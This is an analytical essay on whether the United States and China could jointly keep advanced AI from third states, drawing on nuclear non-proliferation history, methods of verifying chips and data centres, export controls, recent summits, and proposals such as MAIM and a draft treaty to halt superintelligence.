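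The United States combined the two approaches in the case of South Africa. It shared its findings with its allies but publicly relayed South Africa's denials, which its own analysts did not believe. In July 1978 a British minister was still repeating those denials in Parliament when he declined to raise the test site at the United Nations (Hansard, 1978).

This kind of silence can protect a non-proliferation rule for years, but it makes collusion harder. If a great power sometimes hides what it knows, its rival cannot treat a lack of warnings as evidence that nothing is happening. Each power therefore needs its own means of detection, particularly for programmes run by the other's friends.

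### How visible a data centre is

An AI project's chips determine roughly how much electricity it needs. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and a rack of 72 GB300s, the newer chips that Washington approved for the Gulf, draws about 135 kilowatts. Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps a fifth, bringing the total to roughly 1.5 kilowatts per H100 and 2.25 per GB300.

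| Number of chips | Power with H100s | Power with GB300s | Comparable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kilowatts | 36 kilowatts | One rapid charger for electric cars |
| 5,000 | 7.5 megawatts | 11 megawatts | A small commercial data centre |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 225 megawatts | A large AI data centre |

A site with 100,000 GB300s needs as much power as 9 to 22 ordinary commercial data centres, which draw about 10 to 25 megawatts each. It also needs a high-voltage connection, a substation and months of construction. A government could bury the power cable, as Iraq did, but nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the building needs rows of chillers or cooling towers to remove it. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images of this equipment and from building permits.

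By this measure, a big AI project is easier to find than some nuclear ones. A centrifuge plant that can make enough uranium for a bomb each year can run on about 100 kilowatts, the same power as 45 GB300s, and fit inside an ordinary industrial building. A reactor is a fairer comparison because, like a big AI project, it gives off a lot of heat.

Construction gives less warning than it did in the nuclear case. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100 chips in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power. In 2025 an environmental group flew over the site with a thermal camera and reported that 33 turbines were running, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. By then the data centre had been operating for months.

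### Training or serving

Finding a data centre does not show what it is for. The same chips can train a frontier model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, whereas answering a question needs only a small group of them, so the two uses produce different patterns of network traffic and power use. But a developer can disguise these patterns, and newer training methods blur them. Models now learn partly by generating many answers and receiving scores for them, and much of this looks like serving customers from the outside.

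Past uranium enrichment is easier to detect than past AI training. Enrichment sheds microscopic particles of uranium, which inspectors can find years later by wiping a surface with a cloth. Training leaves no such residue, and an operator can erase the logs and move the finished weights elsewhere.

An auditor who tried to rule out a forbidden run by accounting for every chip would need nearly complete records. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run the size of GPT-4's, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, takes about 14 million chip-hours. That is 1.6 per cent of the total, so the auditor would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the chip-hours.

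### Methods of verification

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the fullest survey of ways to detect a forbidden AI programme. It assumes that the violator is a state with ample money and skill, so it fits the United States and China monitoring each other better than the two of them monitoring a smaller country. It also assumes strong political will. It mainly recommends tracking chips from the moment they leave the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, because few factories make the chips and many scattered data centres can increasingly work together as one.

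| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who bought each chip and where it should be | Whether the chip is still there |
| Remote location check | Roughly where a chip is | What it is doing, and where chips that do not answer have gone |
| Inspection and cameras | How many chips a declared site holds | What is happening at sites nobody has declared |
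| Limits on network links | That a group of chips cannot take an efficient part in a large training run | What the chips are doing within the limits |
| Power monitoring | That a large facility exists and is busy | Whether it is training or serving |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything an insider knows | Anything insiders keep to themselves |
| Spying and satellites | Undeclared sites and false declarations | How complete the picture is |

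Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message from a server in Singapore takes four milliseconds to get there and back, the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slower answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because networks also cause delays. Anyone who extracts the key can make a different machine answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering. Nvidia has developed location software along these lines, which its customers can choose to install.

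Limiting network links is one of the more promising ways to control what chips do. Inspectors would let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still serve customers, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not exchange updates with other groups fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

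Other methods would check what the chips compute. A data centre could keep a record of everything its chips did, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the results matched. The rerun would need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve. Another idea is to fit each chip with a secure processor that records its activity and disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

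Most of these technical methods still need years of development. Physical inspection could begin at once, and Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. But a government with something to hide refuses access, as South Africa did. Great powers that supply the chips could make inspection a condition of the sale, as nuclear suppliers did with reactors. They could not impose this condition on a state that had obtained its chips elsewhere.

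Informers are useful at every stage. They can reveal a hidden site, its purpose and its timetable. Colonel Chang did much of this for the Americans in Taiwan. A frontier AI project employs hundreds of people, many of whom have worked abroad and have friends in rival companies. But a small team adapting a downloaded model may have no more than ten members, all carefully chosen.

### Smuggled chips

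The usefulness of a chip registry depends on controls on resale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The wide range is evidence of how hard the smuggling is to observe. Investigators have pieced the trade together from resellers' advertisements, company records and customs data, none of which gives a full count.

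Prosecutions are a firmer source, but they cover only smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for a serious training project. The network's members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

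Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. But at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

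This evidence concerns China, which has far more buyers and money than most third states. A smaller country might find it harder to set up the necessary front companies. But it would need far fewer chips, and their disappearance would be harder to notice. Smugglers have already routed shipments through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which are third states themselves.

### Small and dispersed projects

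At the rate assumed above, 5,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about four months. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and the same chips could perform that many in 23 days. They would draw 7.5 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres. Both models are now well behind the frontier, but a project of the same size can produce a better model every year as training methods improve.

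The same draft agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which the agreement bans training outright, so the limit is strict enough to stop a large run at any one hidden site. To enforce it, inspectors would have to look for equipment worth about $500,000 that uses no more power than an electric-car charger. Satellites could not find such equipment, but the agreement also relies on sales records, informers and surprise inspections.

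A state could also divide a large project among many small sites. Suppose it spreads 100,000 chips over 20 data centres of 5,000 each, and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the purpose of each site. Their chance of discovering at least one is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the chance for each site is only 2 per cent, the combined chance falls to 33 per cent. Dispersal therefore helps only if every site is very well hidden. It also slows training because the sites have to exchange updates over long distances, although engineers are reducing this delay.

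A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is renting, for how long, and usually who is paying. A third state that trains its model on an American cloud is therefore more exposed than one with a modest data centre of its own, even though nobody could distinguish its work from other customers' by satellite.

To compete with the leaders in AI, a state would need something like 100,000 chips in one place, and a site that large is as visible as a nuclear reactor. Other governments can find it while it is still under construction. They have to act then, because the finished site could complete a training run as large as GPT-4's in six days, and its operators could copy the resulting model. A project with 5,000 chips is more like a centrifuge plant, which outsiders tend to discover through purchases or an informer, if at all. A team that adapts a downloaded model on two servers has no nuclear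 counterpart, and other governments will probably learn of its work only when someone talks or the model is used.

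## China as the target of controls and as a possible partner

The United States traces AI chips around the world mainly to keep them out of China, the country it would need as a partner in joint enforcement. It is tempting to conclude that no partnership is possible. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two great powers will jointly deny others a capability only if each accepts that the other will keep it.
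2. American policy aims to keep the most advanced AI from China.
3. China therefore gains from anything that weakens control over the technology, such as a new supplier or a third state full of chips.
4. So the two countries will not enforce such control together.

Whether US controls on China leave room for collusion depends largely on what counts as the capability being denied. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas "the most advanced AI" is a lead that one country holds at a given moment. Washington could try to keep China a year behind and still accept that China will have far better AI than almost any third state. Trying to deprive China of advanced AI altogether would rule out collusion, but refusing to help it improve what it already has may not, since Western governments refused the Soviet Union that kind of help throughout the years when the superpowers colluded.

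### The embargo on the Soviet Union

In November 1949 the United States and several West European allies agreed to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. It met in Paris, had no treaty basis, and kept lists of goods that its members would not freely sell to communist countries. The lists covered arms, nuclear equipment and industrial products with military uses, which came to include computers and precision machine tools. A government needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for an important item. Japan joined in 1952, and the members did not dissolve the committee until March 1994.

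The Soviet Union was a target of Western export controls when it negotiated the NPT, joined the suppliers' talks in London and reported the Kalahari test site. Cooperation continued even when trade relations worsened. In January 1975 the Soviet government cancelled a trade agreement with the United States because Congress had tied its benefits to freedom of emigration. Three months later Soviet officials were in London discussing nuclear exports. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States stopped agreeing to CoCom exceptions for the Soviet Union, yet from the end of 1982 American and Soviet officials met about twice a year to discuss non-proliferation.

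The embargo was compatible with collusion partly because it came too late to deny Moscow the bomb, which the Soviet Union had first tested in August 1949. Before then, the United States had tried to keep the weapon from the Soviets. In 1944 Washington and London set up a trust to buy up the world's known high-grade uranium, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. The superpowers did not work together to hold back other countries in those years, which supports the premise that colluders must accept each other's possession of the technology.

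After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Western governments could hope only to slow the improvement of Soviet forces with their embargo. In the best-known disputes, critics blamed the 1972 sale of American grinding machines for more accurate Soviet missiles, and in the 1980s Washington accused a Japanese and a Norwegian company of helping Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. The embargo continued after the NPT gave Soviet possession of nuclear weapons a legal standing.

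By the late 1960s, the Soviet Union was also close to nuclear parity with the United States. In 1968 it had roughly 900 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, up from a few dozen in 1962. It still had fewer total warheads, but it could devastate the United States in any war, and a somewhat larger or smaller gap made little difference to that ability. CoCom's export controls annoyed Moscow and slowed parts of Soviet industry, but they didn't threaten the nuclear arsenal that made the country a superpower.

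A West German or Indian bomb would not have helped the Soviet Union get the machine tools that the CoCom embargo denied it, so Moscow could resent the embargo and support the NPT without working against itself. With AI, controls on China and controls on the technology's spread to other states would cover the same goods. The chips that Washington might want to keep from a third state are the ones it already keeps from China, and a data centre in Malaysia can rent its computing power to a Chinese company. If Beijing helped to stop such data centres, it would close one of its own ways round American controls. The Soviet case shows that a country under export controls can still help stop a technology from spreading, but China has a reason to refuse that the Soviet Union did not.

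### Neither 1949 nor 1968

| | Soviet Union, 1949 | Soviet Union, 1968 | China in AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it had | One tested device | Enough missiles to devastate the United States | Models a few months behind the best, but far fewer chips |
| Value of a further American lead | High | Low | Unknown, possibly high |
| What controls could still deny it | Rapid growth of its forces | Better components | Training and use on the largest scale |
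| Its policy on the technology's spread | Began helping selected allies within a few years | Wanted to stop it | Lets its companies publish models for anyone |

Judged by its models, China's position resembles the Soviet Union's in 1968. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's latest AI Index, which counted 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences between answers. But private investment in AI was about 23 times larger in the United States, which also has a wide lead in computing power. By those two measures China looks more like the Soviet Union of 1949, with a working product but a much smaller industry behind it.

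Once a superpower could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, more warheads added little to its safety. Nobody has identified a similar level for AI. If models take over a growing share of AI research, a lead of a few months might widen by itself, and what China has now might matter little in two years. A government that expects this has a strong reason to press its lead, and its rival has a strong reason to escape the controls.

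The evidence so far only weakly supports that expectation, since AISI's tests suggest that open models were closer to the frontier in 2026 than in 2025. If the gap keeps narrowing, the United States may come to accept that it cannot keep the technology from China, as it came to accept the Soviet bomb. But that could take a long time, because each new American model makes the lead look worth defending again.

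Some official language already sounds like acceptance. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Among nuclear strategists, strategic stability means that neither side could gain by attacking first, which assumes that both will keep their weapons. But Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by stability, with Washington presenting the summit as a set of deals and Beijing presenting it as a doctrine.

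Treasury Secretary Bessent was similarly ambiguous about AI. Around the time of the summit, he spoke of "the two AI superpowers", which the Fudan article describes as the first public American admission that China is a peer. But he also said the Chinese were substantially behind.

### American chip controls since 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in the aim of US export controls. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies, but Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most foundational ones, including advanced chips. On 7 October the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and the equipment to make them, and said it would normally refuse them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips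 that stayed within the limits, but the department restricted those too a year later.

The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, applied well beyond China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the controls, describes it as a worldwide licensing system with several tiers of countries. Close allies would have bought chips fairly freely, while most other countries would have faced caps. The rule also covered some model weights. It was the closest the United States has come to a non-proliferation policy for AI, and it treated China only as a target. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

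President Trump then eased the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell it the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. The official rule, dated 15 January, replaced a presumption that the Commerce Department would refuse such sales with a review of each case (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test them. The conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed America's, which is a weaker aim than keeping "as large of a lead as possible".

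The same rule requires applicants to list any remote users of the chips who are in Iran, North Korea, Russia or several other countries, or whose parent company is based there. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers. In effect, Washington offers a Chinese company better chips if the company helps to keep them from countries that Washington distrusts. This is a small example of access in return for help with enforcement, though the condition binds a buyer and involves no agreement with Beijing.

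Chinese companies have made little use of the opening. By May, Washington had reportedly cleared about ten of them to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no reports of deliveries and attributed this to Chinese restrictions on purchases. The Fudan article puts more blame on the American terms. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering and hidden access. These explanations are compatible, since a government with such fears would restrict purchases. In November, Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

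On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, this time on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the rate assumed earlier for such chips, they would take about two years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's.

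Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated purpose, which is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips. This wording is stronger evidence for the premise about American aims than January's. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted.

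The same document formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The US government gave up its one general attempt to limit third states on the same day it tightened the controls on China. It is concerned about the five countries it singled out because they are possible routes to China, and it has shown little sign of fearing a Brazilian or Thai frontier model in itself.

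The rules support the premise that American policy aims to keep the most advanced AI from China, but only in the sense that Washington wants China to remain behind. Within one year, Washington shifted in both directions on how far behind. None of these rules would take away the models China already has. In that respect they resemble CoCom more than the attempt to corner the world's uranium.

China protested at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of interfering in trade between China and other countries and violating understandings the two sides had reached. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Yet Xi Jinping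 met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect.

The state of the relationship also affects the controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, directed and wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is also the main American negotiator on AI with China, so he can offer relief from the controls in the talks or threaten more of them.

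### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed on AI | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No new commitments; a first official exchange of views | When they would meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To open a government dialogue on AI | Its date and agenda |
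| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | What "minimum" means and how the military pledge would work |

The Geneva meeting followed a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi the previous autumn. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions. The pledge about nuclear weapons came six months later, at a summit in Lima. The two governments never held a second round of the Geneva talks, and the dialogue lapsed when Trump returned to office in 2025.

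Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived it, though CSIS noted shortly afterwards that only the Chinese government had announced a dialogue. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the leaders had not discussed chip controls. Trump first agreed with him, then said the subject had come up and something might happen. Both sides seem to have found it easier to talk about safety separately from chips.

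In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that some former American officials thought the talks worthwhile even without an agreement, because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This reasoning supports dialogue between rivals even if they never enforce anything together.

After the Washington summit in September, the two governments described their AI agreement in similar words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. In both, the governments announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

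It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Washington also took care to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Roytburg noted that officials had begun discussing guardrails while Trump was rejecting them in public (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

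After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump himself said it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Describing the military pledge in one interview, Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would allow much more automation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

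These texts matter for collusion mainly if they commit the two governments to do something about a third state. The published sentences on the dialogue and the channel give the two countries duties only towards each other. The full terms of each summit, including the one planned for mid-December in Miami, are worth checking for the beginnings of collusion, such as a joint promise to refuse certain sales or to share intelligence about another country's project. An incident channel could carry intelligence of the kind in Brezhnev's message about the Kalahari, but a duty to report one's own accidents would not require either government to share it.

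On nuclear weapons, the two governments do take joint positions about third states. The American account of the May summit includes a "shared goal" of denuclearising North Korea, according to Commersant.ge's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year*. It also includes a statement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to To Vima (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again mentioned their common interest in stopping an Iranian bomb. China protects both countries, so such statements may require little of it. Still, if the two governments can name third states when discussing nuclear weapons, they could do the same for AI. Their silence about third states' AI probably reflects the lack of a shared target more than hostility over chips.

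### China's experience outside the club

China has been a target of such an arrangement. When the superpowers and Britain agreed on a partial test ban in July 1963, Beijing called it a fraud and demanded the destruction of all nuclear weapons. In June 1968 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the NPT a nuclear fraud "jointly hatched" by the United States and the Soviet Union. On this view, two governments still enlarging their own arsenals wanted everyone else to stay defenceless so that they could keep their monopoly and use it for blackmail.

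This was the cartel view of the treaty, and it came from a government the cartel was ready to admit. China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty but stayed out for 24 years. It was hostile to both sponsors and claimed to speak for the countries they were shutting out.

Beijing's actions at first matched its words. In the early 1980s it gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium, according to A. Q. Khan and American officials, and in 1983 it secretly agreed to build a research reactor in Algeria. This is better historical support than anything in the Soviet record for the premise that a power outside the club will weaken the club's controls. But Western governments were relaxing their CoCom embargo on China in those years, because Washington valued it as a partner against Moscow, so the embargo was not the reason for China's nuclear aid. Relaxing the embargo also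 did not secure China's cooperation on nuclear exports.

China joined the NPT in March 1992. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, France had announced that it would join, and Beijing was trying to end its isolation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. China has since defended the treaty, which gives it a privileged place. So its objection to exclusive clubs did fade, but slowly and only after one of the two colluding powers had disappeared.

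The Chinese government now describes AI in similar terms. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercion, and exclusive groups that hinder other countries' development of AI. At the Washington summit, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control and serve people's well-being, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In this view, a country that restricts another's access to AI cannot sincerely ask for its help with safety.

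The Fudan article applies this reasoning to chips, which it describes as the easiest test to verify of both sides' sincerity in the talks. It predicts that Beijing will reject "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access, and argues that China is unlikely to build important computing systems on supplies that Washington could interrupt. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only speed up self-sufficiency. It also reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, most of them in the global South. If Beijing joined Washington in denying chips to some of those partners, it would be doing what it accused the superpowers of doing in 1968.

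Still, China gains from weaker control mainly when the controls are on American chips. It strictly controls rare earths, and its officials share the American worry about criminals who misuse AI. Its interest in weaker chip controls could also change. France stayed outside the NPT for more than two decades, but it joined the suppliers' group in London because it had become an important seller of nuclear technology. If Huawei becomes a major chip exporter, Beijing may start to ask who is buying the chips and what they are doing with them, which would give it a reason to support controls that it does not have as a customer.

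### Relief from controls in return for cooperation

If the controls give China a motive to undermine a joint regime, Washington might remove that motive by easing the controls. The figures from the earlier worked example show when such a trade could work. Suppose Washington still sees its own friend's capability as a loss of 4, but Beijing sees its friend's as an advantage of 3, and everything else stays the same. If both hold their friends back, Washington gains 5. Beijing avoids a loss of 6 but gives up 3 and spends 5, which leaves it 2 worse off, so it refuses.

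Washington can then offer relief from controls. Beijing accepts if the relief is worth more than 2 to it, and Washington still benefits if it loses less than 5 by granting the relief. A deal is therefore possible if the United States loses less than 2.5 units for each unit China gains. Revenue from H200 sales reduces the American loss. But if both governments believe that a lead in AI will decide their future security, Washington may count every gain for China as a large loss, and no deal will be acceptable to both.

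A trade of this kind between the United States and China once worked. In 1985 the two countries signed an agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China, but Congress attached conditions about Chinese exports, and the agreement did not take effect for more than a decade. China dropped the sale of a uranium conversion plant to Iran, and in October 1997 it promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. President Clinton then let the agreement take effect. Iran built the plant itself from Chinese designs, but it did not produce in quantity until the mid-2000s. Both sides' concessions were easier to make than similar ones over AI would be, because China gave up only a minor customer and a civilian reactor in China posed little danger to the United States.

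A similar trade over missiles helped China's military without reliably securing China's cooperation. In the 1990s the United States let Chinese rockets launch American satellites and sought restraint in Chinese missile exports in return. It repeatedly accused Chinese companies of selling missile technology to Pakistan. It also found that American satellite makers had given China advice that could improve its rockets, and in 1998 Congress tightened the rules on satellite exports.

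American sceptics fear the same result with chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the Beijing summit had left strategic competition unchanged. Members of Congress have proposed reviewing chip licences themselves, tracking chips after export and compelling allies to match American rules. CSIS cites a further reason for distrust, the presence of Chinese state hackers inside American energy, water and communications networks.

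Bessent goes further and argues that the American lead makes cooperation possible, because China is interested in guardrails only while it is behind. The timing is consistent with his argument, since China kept talking after each round of new controls. But it has agreed only to measures that required it to sacrifice very little. Pressure may get a government to attend a meeting without making it willing to confront a friend or give up a market. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University quoted in the September ABC News article, thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a way to compete to take "aggressive action together".

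The sceptics' best point is that the United States cannot take back chips it has delivered, while China could stop cooperating the next day. Washington could reduce that risk by renting computing power to China instead of selling it chips, and by stopping the service if Beijing broke its word. Current policy does nearly the opposite, since it permits sales of the H200 and restricts rented access to better chips. But a rental service that is safer for the United States because Washington could switch it off would also be less valuable to China, and the Fudan article expects Beijing to refuse a supply on those terms.

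Washington could instead promise not to add further controls. This would transfer no technology to China, and Washington could still threaten to tighten controls if China failed to do its part. The two governments made a temporary bargain of this kind at Busan in 2025, when each suspended new restrictions on the other. To support collusion, however, the promise would have to depend on what China does about third states, and it would have to hold even though Congress can pass controls of its own.

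The value of any such offer also depends on how long China needs American technology. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, Washington has time to bargain. If Huawei catches up sooner, relief from American controls will be worth less to Beijing just when Washington most needs Chinese help.

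## Proposals for US–China enforcement and the conditions they assume

Trading relief for cooperation would require a scheme for China to cooperate in. Neither government has published one, but researchers have drafted several. These differ most in what they would do about the rival's own AI, which affects what the two powers could jointly demand of third states.

### Threats for rivals, denial for rogue actors

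*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) was written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of an AI data company. It relies on deterrence between great powers. A country that built superintelligence alone might dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either outcome would endanger them, so they would disable the project before it finished. The rivals could start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and bomb it as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it is already taking shape.

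The proposed strategy is to deny "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) access to the technology, because they are less predictable than superpowers. Exporters would need a licence for every advanced chip, and owners would report each resale. Chips could lock themselves if someone moved them to a forbidden country or if a renewable permission ran out. Governments would also agree never to release the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skill.

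Denying the technology to others is the only part of the proposal that requires the United States and China to collude. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to take part out of self-preservation, and recall how the United States helped Russia secure loose uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. Self-preservation is a convincing reason for China to help keep the technology from terrorists, but a less convincing one in the case of pariah states, if those include Iran and North Korea, which China protects. Another difficulty is that tracking chips to stop smuggling would also enforce American controls on China, as in their own example of a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips there.

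The proposal relies on mutual vulnerability instead of each power accepting that the other has the technology. Each power keeps the AI it has, and neither can safely try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues even advise against trying to protect American companies' secrets from rival superpowers, because this would take years and drive away the Chinese researchers those companies depend on.

Deterrence by sabotage requires better detection than nuclear deterrence did. Satellites could count missile silos, but a government would now have to judge how close a rival's software was to a level of capability that nobody has defined. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security at the leading laboratories would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival states watch and interfere. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. They are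 not neutral, since they favour a global halt and helped to draft a treaty for one, but their objection about security does not depend on their risk ratings.

Either great power could also try to stop a third state's AI project by sabotage, without the other's agreement, because a corrupted training run may look like an ordinary fault. In 1963 Kennedy sounded out Khrushchev partly because an open attack on China's nuclear programme could have started a wider war. Sabotage might still cause the kind of crisis that collusion is meant to avoid if the other power protected the third state and discovered who was responsible.

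### A halt run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would stop the United States and China, as well as everyone else, from building superintelligence. The two powers would both renounce the technology rather than accept each other's possession of it, but they would keep the privilege of controlling the rules.

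Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. A company in any member country that wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The council could also amend the treaty for every party, whereas under the NPT the nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment but cannot pass one by themselves.

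States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them set out to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. The other members would promise not to treat this as a provocation, which is roughly the promise Kennedy wanted from Khrushchev. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, whereas North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left the NPT.

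The drafters estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Enforcing the halt against third states would therefore make the two leaders' own restraint worthwhile. This requires a very strong shared interest, and the drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They think governments would act if they believed there was even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction.

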